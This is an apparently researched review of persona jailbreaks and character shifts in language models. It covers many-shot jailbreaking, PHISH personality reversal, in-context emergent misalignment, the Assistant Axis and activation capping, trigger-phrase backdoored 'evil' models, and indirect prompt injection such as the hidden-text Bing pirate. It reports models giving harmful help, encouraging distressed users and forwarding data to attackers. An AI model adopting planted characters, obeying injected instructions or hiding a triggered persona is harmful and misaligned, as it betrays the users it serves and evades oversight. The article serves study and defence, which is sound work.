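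Training a character to refuse unsuitable questions reduced these errors but made the stories dull. Tang and colleagues instead propose a "Narrator Mode", in which the model first expands the character's background and sets a scene that makes sense of the question, then checks that the reply fits. This lowered GPT-3.5's error rate to 36% and made its stories more coherent. None of the characters in the study was harmful, and errors such as Beethoven knowing geology are harmless too. These rates therefore measure how well a model keeps to a role, not how easily someone could get dangerous help from it.

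### What the success rates measure

These studies all report percentages that look alike but measure different things. The rates are also not a guide to current models, because the newest models tested date from 2025.

| Study | What counts as success | Unit of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Harmful content on the topic, as judged by GPT-4 | Each answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, refusal rate | No refusal, even if the reply is harmless | One answer per request |
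| Zhang and colleagues, attack success rate | Harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o-mini | One answer per request |
| Collu and colleagues, automated attack | Dangerous information, with or without a disclaimer | At least one success in up to 20 conversations |
| Tang and colleagues | A reply that does not fit the assigned character | Each reply |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such success rates estimate probabilities that depend on the requests, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if these match closely enough for the question at hand and the judge measures success accurately in both cases.

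The number of attempts alone can make a weak attack look strong. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This is why Collu and colleagues' 39 out of 40 can't be compared with Shah and colleagues' 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each harmful request 50 times without a jailbreak, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. A best-of-20 figure means little unless one knows how often at least one of 20 plain requests would have succeeded.

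Errors by the judge distort the rates too. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Shah and colleagues' hand-labelled sample implies a TPR of 66% and an FPR of about 4%. On those figures, GPT-4's measured 42% would correspond to a true rate of around 62%. But the same correction turns the 0.23% measured without a persona into a negative number, which is impossible. The judge must have made fewer false alarms on plain refusals than on answers in character, so a single correction can't serve for both.

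The requests also differ in difficulty. A model is much more likely to answer a question about the roles of men and women than an explicit AdvBench request for help with a crime. Chouldechova and colleagues found that another study's "harmful" prompts included one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

Differences in how personas are evolved, selected and judged can matter even when two studies use the same algorithm, target model and benchmark. With Zhang and colleagues' persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.6% of the AdvBench requests, whereas Li and colleagues report 43.2% for personas from the same genetic algorithm. Zhang and colleagues evolved their persona on GPT-4o-mini and selected it for a low refusal rate, while Li and colleagues evolved theirs on Llama itself, tested the most successful ones and used a different judge. It is unclear from the two figures how much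 each choice contributed to the gap.

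## Characters built up through examples and conversation

The attacks described so far describe a character to the model and usually name it. An attacker can instead replace the description and name with examples of how the character answers. If a conversation already contains several answers from a reckless speaker, the model becomes more likely to give another. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model reads.

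### How examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the process as Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the speaker has a particular persona, such as a psychopath's, and the other is that it doesn't. The odds of a psychopath start very low. Each answer that fits the persona raises them, though later answers count for less. After N examples,

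log odds = b + γN^(1 − α),

where b is the starting log odds, γ sets the weight of the evidence and α sets how quickly further examples lose force. The persona becomes more likely than not when N passes

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1 − α)).

The change can be sudden. In a made-up example where the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the probability of an in-character answer is 2% after 10 examples, 12% after 24, 50% after 48 and 95% after 96. Someone who tested the model with only ten examples would rarely see an in-character answer.

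Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They showed the model up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, with the answers a psychopath or a narcissist would give, and then asked it about other statements. The persona would say yes to half the statements and no to the other half, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. The full formula, which includes a term for direct intervention on the model's internal activity, predicted the probabilities of in-character answers with an average correlation of 0.98. But the test questions were of the same kind as the examples, so the good fit doesn't show that the persona would affect the model's other behavior.

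### Many-shot jailbreaking

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic attacked models by filling a prompt with a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding the question they wanted answered (*Many-shot Jailbreaking*). The attack became practical because models could read much more text at once. The limit was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and a little over a year later some models could take a million or more, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

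On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 were enough to make models from several developers, including GPT-4, give the answers of a malevolent personality on yes/no questions. These models are now old, but the relation between the number of examples and success is still useful. For n examples, the average of −log P, where P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, followed a power law:

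Cn^(−β) + K.

A lower value means a more successful attack. C sets the initial difficulty of the attack, β sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K sets the level at which the curve flattens. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, so a developer may find it hard to block the attack without weakening ordinary in-context learning. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster and so needed fewer examples.

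Safety training raised C but did not reduce β. If K is zero and β is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same chance of success. This is a much smaller obstacle when the prompt can hold several novels than when it must be short. Training directly against the attack also raised C without reducing β. A warning placed before and after the prompt worked much better, cutting the success rate of one attack from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals only reduced it to 54%.

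The subject of the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests involving deception, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. This would fit a model that infers what kind of speaker the examples come from, because a bigot may be honest, but someone who helps with every other kind of wrongdoing probably isn't. It would also fit a model that learns a broader rule about which requests to answer.

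### Reversing a personality from the user's side

In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's behavior without making any forbidden request, a task they call persona editing. A business gives the model a personality through the system prompt, such as that of a highly agreeable tutor. The attacker tries to reverse that personality but can add text only to the user's side of the conversation. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this through a compromised integration to damage the business's service, in which case the result would be a planted character.

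The PHISH method adds statements from a personality questionnaire, along with the answers that the opposite personality would give, but no instruction for the model to change. Against the agreeable tutor, for example, the added text includes a statement about finding fault with everything, rated as very accurate.

Sandhan and colleagues measured the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Their score is

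(100 / 4|T|) × Σ max(0, dᵢ(afterᵢ − beforeᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the set T of targeted traits, |T| is the number of traits in it, and dᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the intended direction. If the attacker wants to lower agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, the score is 75%. The score therefore measures the size of a shift, not the share of attempts that succeed. The table compares PHISH with a prompt in the style of DAN that openly demands the opposite persona, using a 44-item questionnaire.

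| Model | PHISH | Open demand for the opposite persona |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 77% | 74% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 71% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 81% |
| ChatHaruhi, a role-playing model | 45% | 38% |

GPT-4o ignored the open demand but almost completely reversed its personality under PHISH. A defence that detects requests to play a character would miss PHISH, which contains no such request. However, PHISH scored highest of the nine methods tested on only four of the eight models, and on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku it led an attack that disguises its instructions by less than a tenth of a point.

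The scores also probably exaggerate the change in character, because both the examples and the test consist of personality statements with ratings. In simulated tutoring, mental health support and customer service, the shift reached only about 30% even in the more vulnerable models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. That is still worrying in a mental health assistant, and it would be easy to miss because accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tests fell by one to six points.

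GPT-4o moved steadily towards the opposite extreme of the targeted trait as Sandhan and colleagues added turns to the conversation, each with five examples. Other traits moved too. When the researchers manipulated extraversion, its correlation with openness was 0.94, compared with 0.43 in studies of people. The stronger correlation might mean that the model was moving towards a general type of person, but examples about a different, related trait shifted extraversion by only 1–10%, which suggests a narrower effect.

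None of the three defences tested held up against enough examples. Adding examples of the original personality delayed the change, and paraphrasing the attacker's text worked unreliably. A warning worked best, as with many-shot jailbreaking.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for the broad misconduct that follows training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health or car maintenance. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can produce the effect without further training. They explained this result as a conflict between safety and following the context.

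Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined which features of the context matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. They presented the same examples either as an assistant's earlier answers, with a space for the next one, or as documents to consult. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies and counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

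After the financial examples, 30.6% of replies were misaligned in the first version and 0.6% in the second. After the sports examples, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The first version produced more misaligned replies with all ten sets of examples in each field. Human raters who did not know which version they were reading found a similar gap.

Liu and colleagues also removed every question related to money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, the rates when the examples appeared as the model's earlier answers were still 28.6% for finance and 31.4% for sports. In one case, the model advised a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support and force themselves to adapt. When the examples appeared as other people's words, it instead recommended gradually learning the language and getting to know people.

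A further test used one set of eight financial answers and changed only how the prompt presented them.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Earlier exchanges, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Exchanges labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
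| The documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Harmful text had little effect unless the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. The same instruction produced no misaligned replies when the text gave safe advice.

The effect also varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed it less strongly than Gemini, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak version after examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Gemini was most susceptible after two to eight of the financial examples and less so in longer prompts, where it refused more often. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, more examples kept making the attack stronger.

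Liu and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with the 2024 results, in which narrow examples of discrimination did not carry over to deception. The two studies used different models and different final questions. Anil and colleagues ended their prompts with a request that Claude had learned to refuse, while Liu and colleagues ended theirs with harmless questions, which are unlikely to trigger a model's refusal training.

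### Telling compliance from a character

A model has taken on a character, rather than just complied with a request to answer a forbidden question, if it also gives harmful answers to harmless questions without being asked to, because its bad traits then carry over from one subject to another. To detect this, researchers need to ask harmless questions unrelated to the examples. They also need to check that the same material has no such effect when the prompt does not present it as behaviour to imitate.

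Most jailbreak research doesn't test whether an induced character misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Zhang and colleagues and Collu and colleagues counted answers to harmful requests. Anil and colleagues did the same in their main test. They also got Claude 2.0 to insult people who asked harmless questions, but their examples showed an assistant doing this, so the model was repeating a behaviour, not extending it. Sandhan and colleagues came closer with their simulated tutors and support agents, but they measured changes in personality rather than misconduct.

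Liu and colleagues' 35 unrelated questions are the clearest test of a character. The strongest evidence comes from the version without an instruction to continue because, as Liu and colleagues accept, ordinary instruction-following could explain the results when a model is told to keep up the attitude of a reckless adviser. Another of their experiments produced harmful behaviour with little sign of a broader character. They mixed harmful documents into search results and told Gemini to continue in the same manner. It gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of questions about finance and 54.5% of those about sports. But on the broad set of questions, the financial documents produced misaligned replies only 4.5% of the time, not a statistically significant increase.

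Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also tested ordinary questions. They showed four open models eight overtly evil answers, then gave them about 2,000 prompts from a public chat site. The replies averaged 17 on a scale of evil from 0 to 100, compared with 50 when a system prompt told the models to be evil and 28 after training on insecure code. The trained models behaved worse on prompts that resembled their training data. The prompted models showed no such consistent pattern, so Li, Dai and colleagues argue that training on bad examples does not simply give a model an evil persona. The comparison is less informative about examples in a prompt, because it apparently measured resemblance to the insecure code and not to the eight evil answers.

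A high rate of misconduct on unrelated questions does not show what kind of character the model has adopted. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models after training on thirteen datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Gemini's advice to the lonely migrant was reckless, like the financial and sports advice before it. A reckless adviser can do serious harm, but that character differs from a scheming one, and eight bad investment tips are not evidence that a model would scheme or blackmail.

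## What changes inside the model when the character changes

A model's answers can show that it has taken on a reckless or malicious character, but not how the character produces them. To study this, researchers record a model's internal activity while it plays different characters, then alter the activity and see whether the answers change. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of them use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

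### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the text it is processing.

Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of change across all the numbers at once. To find a direction for rudeness, for example, researchers average the activations over many rude answers and subtract the average over polite ones:

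v = mean(rude) − mean(polite).

The projection of new activations h onto v measures how far they lie along that direction. Researchers can also add a multiple of v while the model writes, which they call steering:

h ← h + αv.

If a positive α makes the answers ruder and a negative α makes them more polite, the direction helps cause rudeness rather than merely accompanying it. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

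Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find such a direction for a character trait, given only a definition of the trait. The main examples are evil, sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up). Steering a model along each vector produced the corresponding trait, and Anthropic proposes measuring activity along the vectors during use to detect changes in a model's personality.

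### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to whole characters in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive mind, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, so it gave 1,200 answers per character. The questions were meant to draw out different answers from different personalities, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

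Lu and colleagues used a second language model to rate how fully each answer adopted the role, and discarded the answers that failed to adopt it. For each character, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, with no system prompt or with one telling it to respond as itself.

Next they looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. The main one was nearly the same in all three models, with ghosts, bards and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lay very close to the consultants' end, but was nearer the middle on the other main directions.

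Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully role-played characters).

The axis measures how far a model is from its default character, the Assistant. It is a poor measure of how wicked the current character is, since an angel is about as far from the Assistant as a demon is.

The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered pre-trained models towards its Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character the pre-trained model could already write.

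### Steering against persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues first tested whether the axis affects how fully a model adopts a role. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, whatever the assigned role.

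They then sampled 1,100 attacks from Shah and colleagues' persona modulation prompts, covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. Steering towards the Assistant reduced these rates substantially. The steered models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

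Steering the models away from the Assistant raised the success rate only slightly, perhaps because the persona prompts had already moved them most of the way.

In another test, the first message assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the second message, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Distance from the Assistant thus explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Much of the rest could depend on the particular character, as models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel.

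### Drift without an attacker

A conversation can also move a model along the axis when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI consistently moved them away from it.

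Messages that moved the models away from their default character included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. Practical questions and clearly defined tasks had the opposite effect.

The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it predicted poorly how far the reply would move from the previous one. A model may therefore stay away from the Assistant mainly because the user keeps sending messages that move it away, and an attacker who wants a character to last may have to keep reinforcing it. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker in illegal stock tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

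Drift can do serious harm without an attacker. Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed they were awakening an AI, even after the user said their family was worried. Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues chose these cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases do not indicate how often this happens to real people.

The finding that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant may not extend to long sessions with agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) paused a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at several points and asked side questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. They compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. On a 0-to-3 scale of Assistant-like manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. For example,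 a model that said it had no preferences after the filler would name Python after the real session.

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's manner can change during technical work. The change often appeared early and did not grow steadily, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A short reminder of the model's role usually reversed it. The study did not measure activations or willingness to do harm, and a trait such as having a favourite programming language is not misconduct, so the results don't show that the agent becomes easier to misuse.

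### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant could make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations h onto it. The rule sets a floor of τ on the projection, even though it is called a cap. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 15, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6v, which raises the projection to 10.

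Lu and colleagues tried many thresholds and ranges of layers. The best setting put τ at the 25th percentile of the projections recorded across all characters, and applied the rule to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the figure as roughly 50%. If the success rates without capping were the same as in the steering test, about a quarter to a third of the attacks would still work after a 60% reduction.

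Capping did not reduce overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, Lu and colleagues chose the setting using these same kinds of test, so the trade-off probably looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. The tests also did not cover fiction or role-playing, where holding a model near its default character seems most likely to harm performance. Capped Qwen did still agree to play the broker, but it redirected the user to legal alternatives or refused.

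Independent evidence is stronger for the axis than for the cap. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 characters and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. They also tested steering on AIM, one of the hand-written characters from 2023, in nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, while steering away raised it to 58%.

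However, the axis differed considerably between languages. Its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. The average default activations in all 30 other languages also fell below the English threshold. A cap set in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, especially those in which the model had probably seen the least text. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translations that no human had checked, although a second run in Swahili produced an axis fairly similar to the first.

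### Whether the axis measures safety

In *The Assistant Vector*, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Spiritual Spell (2026) argues that the axis measures willingness to comply, not safety, and gives examples in which Llama refused a harmful request without capping but complied when capping was applied. The examples come from a public demonstration whose answers vary between runs, and the post doesn't report how often capping had the opposite effect. There are too few examples to count against Lu and colleagues' results from 1,100 attacks. But those attacks were all persona jailbreaks, so the claim that capping could backfire against other kinds of attack remains largely untested.

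Zhong and Li (2026) checked this more directly in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. In two smaller models, they found one direction for a compliant character and another for refusal, and compared both with an Assistant Axis. The table shows the cosine similarities.

| Directions compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis and compliant character | 0.10 | 0.13 |
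| Assistant Axis and refusal | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Compliant character and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |

The signs of the similarities match what Spiritual Spell's argument implies, since the Assistant end leans slightly towards compliance and away from refusal. But the similarities are too small for the axis to simply be a measure of either. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that models steered towards the Assistant mostly gave harmless answers and did not refuse much more often.

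Capping is therefore best seen as a defence against attacks that only work if the model takes on a different character. It would probably do little about harmful requests that the ordinary Assistant already grants, such as the fictional founder's request that GPT-5.5 disguise a payment.

Zhong and Li also tested how a compliant character affects refusal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the compliant direction reduced its refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2%, but only 42% of its answers bypassed the safeguards. Another 56% were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful content. Removing the compliant direction at the layer where they had added it restored refusals to 97%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

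That recovery is close to guaranteed, because removing a direction at the layer where it was just added cancels the addition. Refusals still recovered to 86% when Zhong and Li removed the direction two layers later, which is more informative. They conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the character determines whether the refusal reaches the output. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their evolved personas suppressed refusals without producing many harmful answers. It is less certain where in the network this normally happens, because Zhong and Li chose the layer at which to add the compliant character.

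### A villain feature in GPT-4o

Training can also change a model's character by accident, as when training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the trained model's first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

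To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. One that stood out, which they called the "misaligned persona" feature, was most active in the pre-training text on quotations from morally dubious characters, including a war criminal and a villain in a story.

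Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent or broke off. Models trained on bad data became less misaligned when steered away from it. The steering almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information, so the feature is probably only part of the cause. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to zero.

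OpenAI reports in a footnote that, in the version of GPT-4o it trained for ChatGPT, the feature was most active on prompts that asked the model to adopt an abnormal persona, such as the DAN jailbreak. Training on the data and jailbreaking therefore seem to activate some of the same mechanisms, even though a jailbreak changes only the prompt and not the weights. OpenAI does not report whether suppressing the feature stops DAN from working, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak depends on the feature.

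A model does not necessarily stop being the Assistant when it takes on a new character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that give a model the Assistant's characteristic traits. On average, these features were active in 82% of samples when the model played the Assistant and 57% when it played another character. For each character, at least one of these features was active almost all the time. This may help explain why ChatGPT could answer as DAN but still refuse to help Gorrell steal candy.

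### Training a disposition before the attack

Someone who can train a model can prepare it for a later jailbreak. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on answers to everyday questions about subjects such as health. GPT-5 wrote the answers under instructions to be evil, to be sycophantic or to make things up confidently. The researchers then tried 100 harmful requests, framed to suit the character the model had learned. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained something usable, such as working code or step-by-step instructions.

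| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The training answers were about everyday matters, so the models had not simply memorised answers to the harmful requests. Successful attacks on the evil Qwen model moved its activations along a persona vector for evil, while direct requests that failed did not. Su and colleagues accept that this evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether blocking the vector would stop the attacks. They also compared the trained models mainly with the originals, so some of the increase might come from generally weaker safeguards rather than from the match between character and prompt.

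Training can also hide the character until a trigger phrase appears. Su and colleagues trained other models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to questions without it. With the trigger and a matching prompt, attacks on the evil models succeeded 89% of the time for Llama and 95% for Qwen. Without the trigger, the models refused 95% and 97% of harmful requests, respectively, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. Anyone who builds a product on an open model from an unknown source risks using a model with a hidden character like this.

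Su and colleagues trained two models on the incorrect-advice data from OpenAI's study but, unlike OpenAI, found almost no broad misalignment. Training them on the evil character instead produced a strong effect. The two models were probably much smaller than GPT-4o, which may explain why the incorrect-advice result differs from OpenAI's. A character can spread beyond the subject it was trained on even when the data contains no factual errors, and the evil models lost little general knowledge.

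### The model's picture of the user

A persona prompt that changes the model's character often also implies something about the user. For example, telling the model that it is a research assistant implies that the user is a researcher. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this effect on Llama 2 13B in *Who's asking?*, using 100 requests that a language model had reworded to sound less obviously harmful.

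One study found directions in a model's activations for traits the model might attribute to its user, such as selfishness or altruism. Without steering, the model answered 39% of dangerous requests. Steering it away from seeing the user as selfish raised the rate to 52%, while steering it directly away from refusing raised it only to about 42%. The study's interpretability tests suggest that some perceptions of the user lead the model to read a dangerous question more charitably.

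Claiming to be a good person was much less effective. Of the favourable self-descriptions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues placed before the requests, only those of a curious person clearly increased the number of requests the model answered. They speculate that the model treats people who advertise their virtues as untrustworthy.

The comparison with refusal depends heavily on how the refusal direction was found. The experiment derived it from paraphrased yes/no questions about refusing, whereas Zhong and Li used a method by Arditi and colleagues that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones and yields a direction that strongly controls refusal. The difference between 39% and 52% is also only 13 requests, and human raters agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become more willing to help without any prompt or steering that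 gives it a different character. Persona jailbreaks may work partly because of the user they imply, and a cap on the Assistant Axis might not prevent that effect.

### How far this extends to closed models

In the models studied, characters correspond to measurable patterns of activity, and changing those patterns changes what the models do. The steering experiments are much stronger evidence for this than the correlations are. The finding holds for several families of open models, but these are much smaller or older than today's leading systems. Lu and colleagues studied three models, none of which was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. Anthropic employees took part in the study, but it did not include Claude.

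The main exception is GPT-4o, a closed commercial model that OpenAI could look inside because it owns the model. At least one widely used product therefore has a feature for a misaligned character. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about its successors, which have had different and often longer post-training. Ding and colleagues tested newer closed models, but only through their answers, and a change of manner could have many internal causes.

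A misuser who has the weights of an open model can steer it towards a harmful character or train one in, and can remove any activation cap, all without a jailbreak. If the model is closed, outsiders must work through prompts or any training service the developer offers, and the developer could apply a cap that users can't remove. Lu and colleagues say that using capping in real products remains an open challenge.

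Outsiders can't check whether the latest closed models have an Assistant Axis, or whether a character prompt moves them along it. The developers could check both with fairly little compute. The original procedure took 330,000 role-played answers per model, but Yoo and colleagues recovered almost the same axis with 30 characters and 50 questions.

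## Characters planted through web pages, documents and emails

When a third party plants a character, the victim is the person using the model, who may never see the text that changed its behaviour. People who typed DAN prompts, by contrast, wanted the character they got.

### How outside text reaches a model

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a mismatch of authority, because whoever wrote the hidden instructions has no right to direct the system.

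Suppose a user asks an agent what meetings they have this week. The model writes a request to a calendar tool. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model predicts its next words. The context is now a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's question and the calendar entries, including anything an attacker has written in them. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) simulated this attack with GPT-4o-mini. The tool returned the week's schedule followed by an instruction to forward it to an outside address, and the agent's next step was to send the email.

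*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and listed ways to deliver the injected text. An attacker can publish it on a page that a search engine will find, email it to someone whose assistant reads their inbox, or trick people into pasting it into a chat. People often can't see this text. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings but contained a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT in white, size-one text.

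Developers label the sources of text. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI published a chat format that marks which words come from the developer, the user and the model, partly in the hope of eventually solving prompt injection. But a model may not rely on these labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models infer who is speaking mainly from style, and that they also tend to treat text as the user's if it is simply described that way. The study put the same command, to send data to an outsider, into 212 templates. The attack worked more often when a model's internal activity represented the command more strongly as the user's, even after controlling for the role each template declared.

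The grammar of the injected text can also affect how often an injection succeeds. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that injections against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded 83.0% of the time when written in the first person, 54.4% in the second person and 48.1% in impersonal language. One possible reason is that first-person text is easier to mistake for the user's words or the model's own.

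An attack also fails if the agent never reads the text. In Rashidi's tests, GPT-4o-mini obeyed the injected command in 60% of trials when it was in the first tool's result, 20% when it was in the second and 10% when it was in the third. Much of the drop was because the agent finished the task before using the later tools.

### The pirate and Sydney

One of the first planted characters was a pirate. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Edge browser could let Bing Chat, a chatbot based on GPT-4, read the page they had open. Greshake and his colleagues hid text in a web page by setting its font size to zero. The text said that an unrestricted bot with a pirate accent had taken over the assistant's job, and it gave the bot a secret goal of finding out the user's real name.

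Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* reproduces part of the resulting conversation. Bing said in a pirate's voice that it was filling in for the regular chatbot, which was offline because of technical difficulties. The user only had to chat while the page was open, without asking about it. Greshake told Vice that the injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. In another demonstration, Bing claimed to be placing an order for the user and asked for their credit card details. Microsoft replied that the technique worked only in a preview version of Edge and that it was taking action to protect customers.

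The accent made the attack easy to notice, but Greshake calls it optional. A bot with the same secret goal but Bing's usual manner would presumably have been harder to spot.

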